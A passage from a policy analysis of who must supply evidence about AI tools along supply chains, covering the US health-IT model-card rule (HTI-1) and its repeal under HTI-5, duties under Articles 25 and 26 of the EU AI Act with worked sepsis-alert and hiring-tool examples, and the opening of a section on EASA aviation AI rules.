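Vendors also had to analyse the validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy of each tool they supplied, reduce the risks they found, and control how they acquired and used data. They submitted a summary to the certifying body. According to the guide, vendors did not have to review other parties' risk-management information. A vendor whose tool was built on a lab's model could apparently meet these requirements without asking the lab what problems it had found.

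The EHR Association, which represents record vendors, objected mainly to the timetable. According to Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule*, it thought the final rule had narrowed the duty but still left too little time to develop, test and install the changes. Vendors had until 31 December 2024, less than a year after publication. AHIMA (2024), the association of health-information managers, listed the duty among the provisions it supported.

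### Who could fill in the form

The form had 31 items, called source attributes, in nine groups. A completed form is often called an AI model card. Most items can be matched to one party likely to know the answer, although ONC did not group them that way. In the table, "toolmaker" means the firm that built the predictive tool, which may be the record vendor.

| Group and number of attributes | Examples | Who could truthfully fill it in | Attributes with a "not available" option in the rule |
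|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Contact details, source of funding, type of output | Toolmaker | 0 |
| Purpose (4) | Intended patients and users; whether the tool informs or replaces a decision | Toolmaker | 0 |
| Cautions (2) | Unsuitable settings, known risks | Toolmaker, with reports from hospitals | 0 |
| Development (4) | Exclusions from the training data; use of race, sex or date of birth as an input | Whoever trained the model | 0 |
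| Fairness process (2) | Steps to reduce bias | Whoever trained the model | 0 |
| External validation (4) | Where an outside test took place and who ran it | Whoever ran the test | 4 |
| Measured performance (5) | Validity on the maker's own data and on outside data; studies of patient outcomes | Toolmaker for its own data, outside testers and hospitals for the rest | 3 |
| Maintenance (4) | How often someone checks validity; results on local data | Toolmaker for the process, hospital for the local results | 2 |
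| Updates (2) | How often the tool changes | Toolmaker, or the lab if it controls the model | 2 |

A firm that builds a sepsis alert often trains the model too, so it is both lab and vendor and can answer most of the questions. If it builds on a lab's language model instead, its answers for the six attributes on development and fairness depend largely on what the lab will disclose.

The rule let vendors mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable. In September 2024 ONC added to its guide that a vendor could enter "Unknown" for other missing attributes, particularly for old tools, if it had made a diligent effort to find the information. For example, some hospital software uses risk formulas from medical journals, and the vendor has never had the patient data used to develop them.

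Only two attributes, the tool's validity and fairness in local data, need data that the hospital alone has, and both are important.

### One sepsis alert, bought three ways

Suppose a hospital can get a particular sepsis alert by three routes. Under the final HTI-1 rule, the duties differed between the routes, even though the software, patients and nurses were the same.

| How the hospital gets the alert | Who had to describe it | Who had to manage its risks |
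|---|---|---|
| The record vendor built it | Record vendor | Record vendor |
| The record vendor licenses it from a toolmaker and includes it in the certified product | Record vendor, using the toolmaker's facts | Record vendor |
| The hospital buys it from the toolmaker and connects it to the record | Nobody; the record vendor provides a blank form | Nobody |

When a hospital buys a predictive tool directly, the toolmaker, which has no certificate, holds the evidence that the certified record vendor lacks. The hospital can ask the toolmaker for the 31 answers and enter them itself, but the certification rule gives the toolmaker no reason to reply. A record vendor could also have avoided the paperwork by letting hospitals sign their own contracts with toolmakers. Under the 2023 proposal, staff would at least have seen a notice that the information was missing.

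Even an accurate and complete card needs careful reading. In an invented example, the alert catches 80% of patients with sepsis and goes off by mistake for 10% of patients without it. Two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 600 | 200 |
| Cases the alert catches | 480 | 160 |
| False alarms | 940 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 34% | 14% |

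With *p* for the share of patients who have sepsis, *s* for the share of cases the alert catches and *f* for the false-alarm rate among everyone else:

share of alarms that are right = *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Nurses at hospital A get about two false alarms for every real one, while nurses at hospital B get six and may well start to ignore the alert. A toolmaker that tested its product only at hospital A could fill in every field it had evidence for and still give hospital B the wrong idea of how many false alarms to expect.

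The form had standard fields, but ONC did not say which measures of validity or fairness vendors should use, so the numbers in those fields were not necessarily comparable. As the table shows, one vendor could truthfully report 80% for this alert, and another could report 34% for an identical product.

### The repeal

ONC proposed to withdraw the duty in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect, in a package known as HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026) describes it as well short of the overhaul that ONC had first proposed. The final rule still withdrew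 the model-card requirement.

According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, vendors no longer have to display the source attributes of predictive tools or manage those tools' risks as a condition of certification. The continuing duty to review and update the attributes and risk-management practices also ends. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December 2026 in its report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, with three of the rule's amending instructions taking effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for both the attribute and the risk-management requirements.

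Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients; the cost of compliance discouraged investment; and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. At the proposal stage, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC argues more generally that fewer requirements will help new firms enter the market, which would give hospitals more products to choose from.

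HHS expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. This figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it can't be compared with the value of the model cards alone.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, said on the day the package was released that it was pleased to see ONC adopt a number of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention model cards. Nonalgorithmic reports that most of those who commented on the cards wanted to keep them. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels on food, and HealthLeaders' *This Will Raise Stakes for Health System Governance, Says AG* (2026) reports that he asked HHS to reconsider. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, HHS officials had described what the health sector wanted from the department on AI, and Olsen's *HHS details takeaways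 from sweeping AI request for information* (2026) lists help with evaluating AI tools among the requests.

### Did anyone read the cards?

ONC's point about clinicians is plausible, since a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert is unlikely to stop and read about the training data. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, says vendors could also put the information behind a link. People open links less often than they read what is already on the screen.

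But ONC's design did not depend on clinicians reading the cards at the bedside. The 2024 rule required access only for "a limited set of identified users", and ONC's guide explains that a hospital could restrict it to a small group with the right privileges. The software would still have met the rule if a hospital had given the cards to its AI committee and to no nurses. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the cards were intended for people who buy software, check compliance and monitor quality, because they needed a common minimum of information to compare vendors and audit tools already in use. Some public comments to ONC made the same argument.

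There is little evidence about who read the cards. Nonalgorithmic agrees with ONC that few clinicians looked at them, but does not cite how many did or how many committees used them. A useful study would need to count both, as well as the fields that vendors left as "Unknown".

The number of hospitals that used the cards matters because a card replaces work that each hospital would otherwise do separately. As an invented example, suppose a vendor spends $100,000 to prepare a card, and a hospital without one spends $4,000 of staff time getting the same facts from the vendor. The card breaks even if 25 hospitals would otherwise have asked, and saves $1.5 million if 400 would have. If only ten would have, it wastes $60,000, unless it also prevents harm at hospitals that would never have asked. ONC's argument works if committees ignored the cards as much as clinicians did, but its observation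 about clinicians doesn't show whether committees did.

### The wrong party, or a missing one

For tools that record vendors built themselves, it is hard to argue that the duty failed because ONC gave it to the wrong party. The vendor wrote the software and usually trained the model, so it held the evidence for most of the form. It could not know how a tool would perform at a particular hospital, but the rule let it mark the fields for that information as unavailable.

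The reading fits other firms' tools better. Record vendors had good reason to resist a duty to describe products they had not made. However, the final rule relieved them of that duty without assigning it to anyone else. It moved from something like a single-holder rule towards a role-based one, but it gave toolmakers no duty because the certification programme had no authority over firms that did not want a certificate.

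ONC could have forbidden record vendors to connect any tool whose form was blank. That would have given toolmakers a strong reason to fill it in, but it would also have let record vendors, who sell their own sepsis alerts, decide whether a competitor's paperwork was good enough. Congress could instead require anyone who sells a predictive tool to a hospital to describe it, whether or not the seller holds a certificate.

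It is also too early to call the duty a failure. It had applied to vendors for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, and a hospital that signed a long contract in 2024 may not have had a chance to use the cards in a purchase. Placing the duty on vendors does not explain the lack of standard measures, because any party could have filled in the performance fields with whichever figure looked best.

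### What hospitals can find out for themselves

The opposite worry, that the repeal leaves hospitals to look for evidence they cannot reach, is true of some of the evidence. But Hospital B does not need the toolmaker's help to count its alerts, compare them with the final diagnoses and find that only 14% are right. Finding the 40 missed cases takes more work, because someone has to review patients who triggered no alert. Both jobs fall to the hospital under any rule, since the data are in its own records.

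The hospital cannot tell from its own records how the toolmaker built the product. If the toolmaker left pregnant patients out of the training data, one line on the card would be enough to warn the hospital's committee. Without that line, the hospital might need years to notice a problem, because it sees few cases of sepsis in pregnancy.

Medicare's test of AI-assisted treatment approval shows how much an organisation can learn from results alone, without a model card. The test, called WISeR, is running in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, and Nonalgorithmic reports what they contained. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The AI was not necessarily wrong in all those cases, because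 reviewers may have had more information, but the figures do show how much human review changed the outcomes.

Hospitals would need similar records of how often staff overrule an alert. HTI-1 required health-record software to collect users' feedback on alerts, including the action they took, but ONC's guide limits the requirement to alerts based on published guidelines and similar fixed rules. Predictive tools were exempt, and users could decline to give feedback in any case. So even before the repeal, the rule did not guarantee any evidence of how often people catch a tool's mistakes, which was also the hardest figure to get in the mechanic's example.

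Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to get facts about development by writing the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and asking for them again with every model update. This is flow-down without a regulatory duty behind it. A chain with fifty hospitals can probably get such a clause, but a small rural hospital that already uses one vendor's record system has little bargaining power and may not employ anyone who could judge the answers. Vendors might keep publishing the cards they have already written, since most of the work is done, but without the duty to update them the cards will become less reliable as the models change.

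The remaining federal safeguards don't fill this gap. Many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review, so Nonalgorithmic counts the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal minimum left for them. That rule applies to those who use the tools. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC told clinicians that the information from vendors could help them comply with it. From 28 December clinicians will still have to comply, but the certification programme will no longer require vendors to give them that information.

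## The EU AI Act: one provider answers, suppliers must help

American record vendors will soon be free to stop describing their predictive tools, while the EU has tightened its rules. Its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, holds one company responsible for each high-risk system and requires that company's suppliers to help it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to list some of the help suppliers owe and to introduce fines for withholding it.

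Under the Act, the provider answers for an AI system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In most supply chains this is the vendor. The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, has fewer duties. The lab has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks.

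A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes sorting job applications and marking students' work. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU safety law already requires an outside check, as with many medical devices. Since July, AI that only assists users or adds convenience has counted as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health or safety, so many workplace assistants probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The rules also exclude almost all of aviation, which the EU regulates through aviation law. A hiring tool is therefore a better test case here than the mechanic's assistant.

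### The new dates

Accounts of the amendment give different adoption dates, probably because it passed in stages. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council of member states decided on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the text on 8 July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official version, is dated 8 July. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July.

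An amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 13, 25 and 26 start to apply on those dates. The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply yet. The lab's duty to document its model has applied since August 2025.

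A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only when its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers for years. But labs retire old model versions, so the vendor will soon have to switch to a different model. The amendment doesn't settle whether that counts as a significant design change. If it does, the vendor would take on the full set of high-risk duties because a lab retired a model.

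### What each party has to prove

Article 16 gives the provider twelve duties, according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an online copy of the amended text. The broadest is to ensure that the system meets all the technical requirements for high-risk AI. The provider must demonstrate this if a national authority asks and gives its reasons.

| Article | Who has the duty | What that party must be able to show |
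|---|---|---|
| 16 | Provider | The whole system meets the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security |
| 13 | Provider | The instructions for use explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and need for human oversight |
| 26 | Operator | It followed the instructions, gave oversight to competent people, supplied suitable data where it controls the data, watched for problems and kept its logs for at least six months |
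| 53(1)(b) | Lab | It gave current documentation to firms that build the model into their systems |
| 72 | Provider | It has a plan for collecting evidence of performance after sale, and follows it |
| 73 | Provider | It reported serious incidents on time and investigated them |

Only the provider has to prove how well the assembled system works. An employer that followed the instructions does not have to show that its hiring tool ranks people accurately. The lab can meet Article 53(1)(b) by handing over documents. Annex XII sets their minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is for, the lab's acceptable-use policy, the release date, the model's size and design, and the type and origin of its training data. The documents must also give a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limits. But the annex doesn't list error rates, bias test results or advance notice of changes.

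Usually nobody outside the provider checks its evidence before sale. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor. The provider of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment, so a gap in the evidence may stay hidden until an authority asks.

Once a tool is sold, Article 72 lets the provider draw on data from operators, and Article 26 requires operators to report problems. An employer that has reason to think the tool presents a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must tell the provider and the authority and stop using it. It must report serious incidents immediately. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the authority, and less time if someone has died or the harm is widespread. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as serious incidents, so discrimination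 by a hiring tool could qualify.

Article 26 requires operators to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. A vendor that wants to know how often recruiters overrule the tool can therefore tell employers to record it, and the employers have a legal reason to comply. This lets the vendor get some evidence about end users without negotiating for it. The American health-record rule did not provide this for predictive tools.

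### Three ways to become the provider

A product can change on its way down the supply chain, and Article 25 decides who answers for it afterwards. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended article, a firm becomes the provider of another company's system if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The firms may divide the duties differently by contract.
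2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The manufacturer of a product such as a medical device is the provider of its AI safety component if the component goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's name.

The third route requires no change to the AI itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company is now the provider of a high-risk system, although the assistant is the same one other customers use to draft emails.

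Other cases are less clear. An employer might license the assistant for all its staff, and HR staff might start using it to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank the candidates themselves. University teachers might use it to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the exams by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many such organisations into providers. They would then have to prove that the assistant meets the high-risk requirements, with less evidence about it than anyone else in the chain.

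An AI agent may start screening applicants as a step in a larger task, without anyone deciding to use it for hiring. The third route fits this case badly because it assumes that someone changed the system's purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification extend to linked and agentic systems whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. That helps decide whether the system is high-risk, but not who its provider is.

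### The first provider's duty, and the way out of it

When another firm becomes the provider of an AI system, the original provider loses that status for that system. Article 25(2) still requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and supply the information, access and assistance it needs. Under the July amendment, this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

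The duty to disclose known failures may be the most useful. A vendor can test for faults it suspects, but a list of known failures also alerts it to faults it would never have thought to look for.

The first provider does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The Act prescribes no wording. A clause that forbids use in any high-risk system under the AI Act would presumably be enough. A clause that only requires a person to review each hiring decision probably would not, because it allows the use on a condition. Schnurr asks the Commission to clarify where such a restriction must appear and whether the provider has to back it up with technical safeguards.

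The new fines make this opt-out more attractive. Breaching the duties to help in Article 25 can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and mid-sized firms, whichever is lower). A company that sells a general assistant can remove much of this risk by adding one sentence to its terms of use. Some customers will build hiring tools on the assistant anyway, and the company will still collect their fees. Those customers will have all the provider's duties but no claim to the evidence under Article 25(2).

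### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies more widely, to any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The words "AI model" are new. The provider and the supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give, and this help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act.

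This is flow-down with a legal duty on both parties. The lab in the airline example could refuse to negotiate, but a lab that supplies a high-risk hiring tool must have some kind of agreement. But the article leaves the details and the price to the parties, so a small vendor may still have to accept the lab's standard terms.

Parts of the article are hard to apply. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source components unless the component is a general-purpose model. A lab that lets anyone download its model would therefore need written agreements with vendors it has never heard of, although Article 53 excuses most such labs from giving those vendors documentation. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, so suppliers have to rely on recital 88, in the Act's explanatory introduction, which protects their intellectual property in general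 terms.

Paragraph 4 also has no opt-out. Schnurr points out that a company might validly rule out high-risk use and owe nothing under paragraph 2, but still have to help under paragraph 4 because its product is a component of someone else's high-risk system.

### Straight from the lab, or down the chain

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two routes evidence can take when more than two firms are involved. In a direct arrangement, every supplier deals with the provider, so a hiring-tool vendor gets one set of facts from the assistant's maker and another from the lab. In a chain-based arrangement, the lab informs the assistant's maker, which passes on what the vendor needs.

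Schnurr accepts that the wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct arrangement but recommends the chain. A provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier beyond the provider's accountability horizon, and that supplier may not know its product is part of a high-risk system. An AI agent may connect to a web service only at runtime, when nobody is there to sign an agreement. Contracts already link each firm to the next, and each firm knows its own suppliers.

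Schnurr therefore proposes that suppliers should owe help under Article 25(4) only if they have a direct contract with the provider that concerns the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, which would give them the missing opt-out. The opt-out would not protect a supplier that had such a contract and knew about and accepted the high-risk use, for instance because it had marketed its product for hiring. Without such limits, Schnurr argues, duties meant for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might stop serving high-risk customers such as hospitals.

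Even a supplier with a direct contract could turn down some requests. The provider would have to tie each request to a specific duty under the Act and could not demand more than the state of the art allows. It could ask for more from suppliers whose products affect the system's risks more. Presumably, a hiring-tool vendor could ask a lab how it tested its model for bias in ranking people but could not ask for the whole training set. At a minimum, the supplier would have to provide the relevant facts that the provider cannot reasonably obtain itself.

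Schnurr matches the sensitivity of the information to one of three channels.

| Channel | Suitable information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Purpose, main functions and the versions described | Suppliers will not publish sensitive facts |
| Exchange between the two firms, under a confidentiality agreement | Performance, test methods, answers to questions about a particular use | The firms need a contract |
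| A regulator or trusted third party | Internal procedures, sources of data, security weaknesses | Article 25(4) does not provide for it |

Suppliers should tell the provider about some things, such as updates, without being asked, because the provider may not know to ask. They should share other information on request, such as when the provider is investigating an incident. Reports should also go back up the chain, so that a lab learns of failures in products that use its model.

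The third channel raises a legal problem. Two firms can arrange by contract for a trusted third party to check the evidence and report to the provider. If the supplier sends the evidence to a regulator instead, it is no longer helping the party the Act names. Schnurr thinks guidance could allow this, but guidance seems a weak basis for changing whom a legal duty protects.

Who builds the hiring tool also affects which regulator receives the evidence. If one company makes both the model and the tool, the Commission's AI Office supervises both. If a separate vendor builds the tool, a national authority normally supervises the tool while the Commission supervises the model, so the authorities would have to pass the lab's evidence between them.

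CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) presents both of Schnurr's papers, which came out on 22 June. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, universities and companies. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions, but Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input. Company members also discussed the drafts with regulators and civil society groups.

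The direct-contract rule would relieve suppliers further up the chain, but not all of its supporters would benefit. Microsoft is in the middle of the chain because its Copilot assistant uses a model from OpenAI, and the proposal would leave most of the evidence collection to companies in that position. The freedom to rule out high-risk use would help every supplier. The final amendment, which came two weeks after the papers, makes the direct-contract rule harder to read into the Act because lawmakers added AI models to Article 25(4) by name without requiring a direct contract.

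### A hiring tool on someone else's assistant

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool much like the one in Schnurr's example. The vendor builds it on an assistant from an assistant maker, which licenses the model from a lab and adds its own instructions and filters, along with web search from a search company. For each application, the tool retrieves the job description and scoring guide from the employer's files, lets the assistant look up the applicant's former employers on the web, and gives the recruiter a score with reasons. The vendor is the provider because it gave a general assistant a high-risk purpose. It has a contract with the assistant maker but none with the lab or the search company.

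The table applies the direct-contract rule and assumes the assistant maker has not ruled out high-risk use. "Cannot get" means the vendor has no right to the evidence, although someone might volunteer it.

| Evidence the vendor needs | Article it serves | Who has it | Can the vendor get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the assembled tool, and differences between groups of applicants | 15 | Vendor, by testing | Yes |
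| The assistant's standing instructions and filters | 9 | Assistant maker | Yes, subject to trade secrets |
| The assistant's known failures | 9, 15 | Assistant maker | Yes |
| The model's intended tasks, and an outline of its training data | 9, 10 | Lab | Yes, if the assistant maker passes on the Annex XII documents |
| The lab's bias tests, and gaps in its training data | 10 | Lab | Cannot get |
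| The model's known failures | 9, 15 | Lab | Cannot get |
| Advance notice of a change to the model | 72 | Lab | Cannot get |
| Logs of the model's work on one application | 12 | Lab | Cannot get |
| Incidents in other products that use the model | 73 | Lab | Cannot get |
| The web pages used for one application | 12 | Assistant maker | Yes, if the assistant saves them |
| Changes in how the search company ranks pages | 15, 72 | Search company | Cannot get |
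| Whether the employer's scoring guide is current | 26, 72 | Employer | Yes, through the instructions for use |
| How often recruiters overrule the score | 72 | Employer | Yes, through the instructions for use |
| Whether rejected applicants would have done the job well | 15 | Nobody | Cannot get |

The lab has five of the seven items that the vendor cannot get. The lab is sure to share only the Annex XII documentation, and only with the assistant maker. The vendor might be able to claim a copy directly from the lab, since its tool also runs on the model, but Article 53 is unclear on whether firms two steps from the lab are entitled to one.

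The rest stays with the lab because the assistant maker is not itself the provider of a high-risk system and so has no claim on the lab under Article 25(4). Schnurr wants each supplier to get what it needs from its own suppliers but acknowledges that the article mostly does not cover these exchanges, which depend on the firms' contracts. The assistant maker could ask the lab for the bias tests, be refused and tell the vendor so. If an authority later decided that the tests were necessary, the assistant maker might be fined for not providing something it never had. This would give it a strong reason to rule out high-risk use, and the vendor would then also lose information about the assistant's instructions, filters and known failures.

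Under the direct reading of Article 25(4), the vendor could demand help from the lab, because the lab supplies an AI model used in the tool. But the vendor may not know which lab it is, and the lab may never have heard of the vendor. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches. Once the provider of a high-risk system asked for help, each firm in the chain would have to pass the request to its own supplier, and that supplier would have to answer. Each firm would still deal only with firms it knows, but the lab could no longer refuse without consequences. Schnurr leaves it to future guidance to settle how far up the chain the duties should go.

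All of these rules are harder to apply to the search company. The new fine applies to "providers and operators", and a company that supplies web search but no AI may be neither under the Act's definitions.

Passing a question along the chain also takes longer than asking the lab directly. Suppose an employer reports that the tool has given low scores to every applicant from one country. The assistant maker takes five days to forward the vendor's question, the lab takes seven to investigate, and the assistant maker takes another five to send back the answer. The vendor learns the cause on day 17, two days after its report was due. The vendor can still meet the deadline because Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, but the authority will not yet know whether other products built on the same model have the fault.

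### What the vendor can find out by testing

Some of the missing evidence matters less than it appears to in the table, because the vendor can switch parts of the tool on and off. Suppose the vendor runs 20,000 pairs of CVs through the tool, and the CVs in each pair differ only in whether the applicant appears to be a man or a woman. It gets the results below (all figures are invented).

| Setting | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
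|---|---|---|---|
| Web search on | 30% | 27% | 3 points |
| Web search off | 30% | 29% | 1 point |

The search accounts for two of the three points. The vendor can remove that part of the problem by leaving the search off, without knowing how the search company ranks pages. Chance is also unlikely to explain the remaining point, given so many pairs. The vendor can look for its source by changing the scoring guide or its own instructions and, if neither makes a difference, trying an assistant that uses another model.

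A vendor that tests the model still needs the lab's list of known failures. For example, the lab may have found that its model underrates people whose CVs were translated from Polish, and a vendor that has never thought of translated CVs will not test for this. The vendor also needs the lab to give notice of changes to the model, because testing can't reveal them in advance.

Without any new contracts, labs could publish the date of each model change and a list of known failures. This information would reach every vendor at once, however many firms stood between them and the lab. Most labs would have to publish more than Abraham and Bucknall found in their survey.

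### When a change makes a new system

A later change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the provider can skip tests of anything the change did not affect. If another firm made the change, that firm becomes the provider under the second route in Article 25.

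Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Schnurr finds other changes harder to classify, such as using the tool for every job in the company, retraining it on the past year's applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor switching to a newer model.

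The vendor could accept most model updates without a new assessment if its first assessment set a test for later versions to pass. For example, the test could require the model to shortlist matched men and women at rates within one percentage point of each other on a fixed set of CVs. Carmakers use similar conditional guarantees. But the vendor has to know when the lab changes the model. Otherwise, it must either test continuously or risk selling a system that no longer matches its assessment.

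It is also unclear who made the modification in that case. The second route applies to any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the Act doesn't exclude a lab that replaces the model underneath someone else's product. Treating the lab as the provider would put the duties on the firm that caused the change. But the lab may not know that the hiring tool exists, and it has no access to the scoring guides or the recruiters' decisions.

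Small changes can add up across updates. Suppose each of five updates widens the gap between men and women by 0.4 points. A vendor that compares each version only with the one before will never see a change above a one-point limit, although the gap has grown by two points. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider periodic checks for such drift, but notes the extra work for companies. A vendor can catch it with less work by comparing every new version with the one it first assessed.

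A change to one AI system can also make another perform worse. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn of deterioration afterwards. The second sets its alarm thresholds from the first one's scores. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also shifts its scores, so the second may perform worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and neither provider has to reassess the pair.

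### The one-third test for altered models

The Commission applies a separate test to general-purpose models. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Few vendors will come close to the limit. If a lab trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the limit is a third of that, or 10²⁵. If the hiring-tool vendor then trains the model further on old job applications with 3 × 10²¹ calculations, it has used one ten-thousandth of the lab's amount. A vendor that cannot find out or estimate the lab's figure instead uses a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

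The computing power a change uses is a poor guide to its effect on applicants. The vendor could change the order of half the shortlist by training the model further or by adding a sentence to its instructions, which requires no training. Either change could be a substantial modification of the hiring tool while leaving the lab as provider of the model. The lab's documentation would then describe the original model, and only the vendor would have evidence about the altered one.

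### Guidelines and model contracts

The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25 and, since the July amendment, Article 26. The AI Office may also publish free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers. In June 2026 Schnurr described both as still to come, and neither seems to have appeared by early December.

The Commission has made more progress on its guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that it published a draft on 19 May 2026. It must also publish guidance on monitoring after sale by 2 September 2027, with a template that providers may use. The amendment sets no deadline for the guidelines on Article 25.

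According to Schnurr, providers are already asking their suppliers what help they can expect. A hiring-tool vendor that signs a three-year contract with an assistant maker in early 2027 will still have that contract when the high-risk rules start to apply that December. Unless the guidance arrives first, the two firms will have to decide for themselves what "necessary" help means.

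## Aviation: approved airlines, unapproved models and certified data suppliers

An airline that buys an AI assistant cannot use Article 25 to get evidence from its suppliers, because the AI Act leaves almost all of aviation to aviation law. Article 108 only obliges the EU to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. Those requirements are in Section 2 of Chapter III, while the suppliers' duty to help is in Section 3. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says its proposed AI rules respond to Section 2. Unless later rules add a similar duty for suppliers, a lab can decline to help an airline without breaching the Act.

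### Who holds the approvals

Aviation authorities approve organisations as well as aircraft. Each approval covers one type of work, and the holder is responsible for that work even when it uses outside suppliers.

| Approval | Usual holder | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Maker of the aircraft, engine or equipment | The design meets the safety rules, and the manuals explain how to keep it safe |
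| Production | Factory | Each aircraft or part matches the approved design |
| Maintenance | Repair company, or the airline's own workshop | Competent staff do the work according to current manuals |
| Operation | Airline | Crews, procedures and aircraft are fit for each flight |

Pilots and mechanics also hold personal licences. After maintenance, an authorised person signs a release before the aircraft flies again.

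An AI lab normally holds none of these approvals, since it does not design, build, maintain or fly aircraft. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the agency's work on AI rules, lists the groups the rules will affect, including design, production and maintenance organisations, airlines, air traffic services and training schools. The list does not include AI labs. A vendor may hold an approval for other reasons. Textron, for example, designs the aircraft that its assistant covers.

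In the maintenance example, an approved design organisation writes the manual and a licensed mechanic uses it, but the vendor and the lab are now between them.

### The proposed AI rules

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to them as of September. The proposal contains general standards, which a second proposal will apply to individual fields of aviation.

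EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system, such as the mechanic's assistant, helps a person find information, analyse it or decide. A Level 2 system makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention as it runs.

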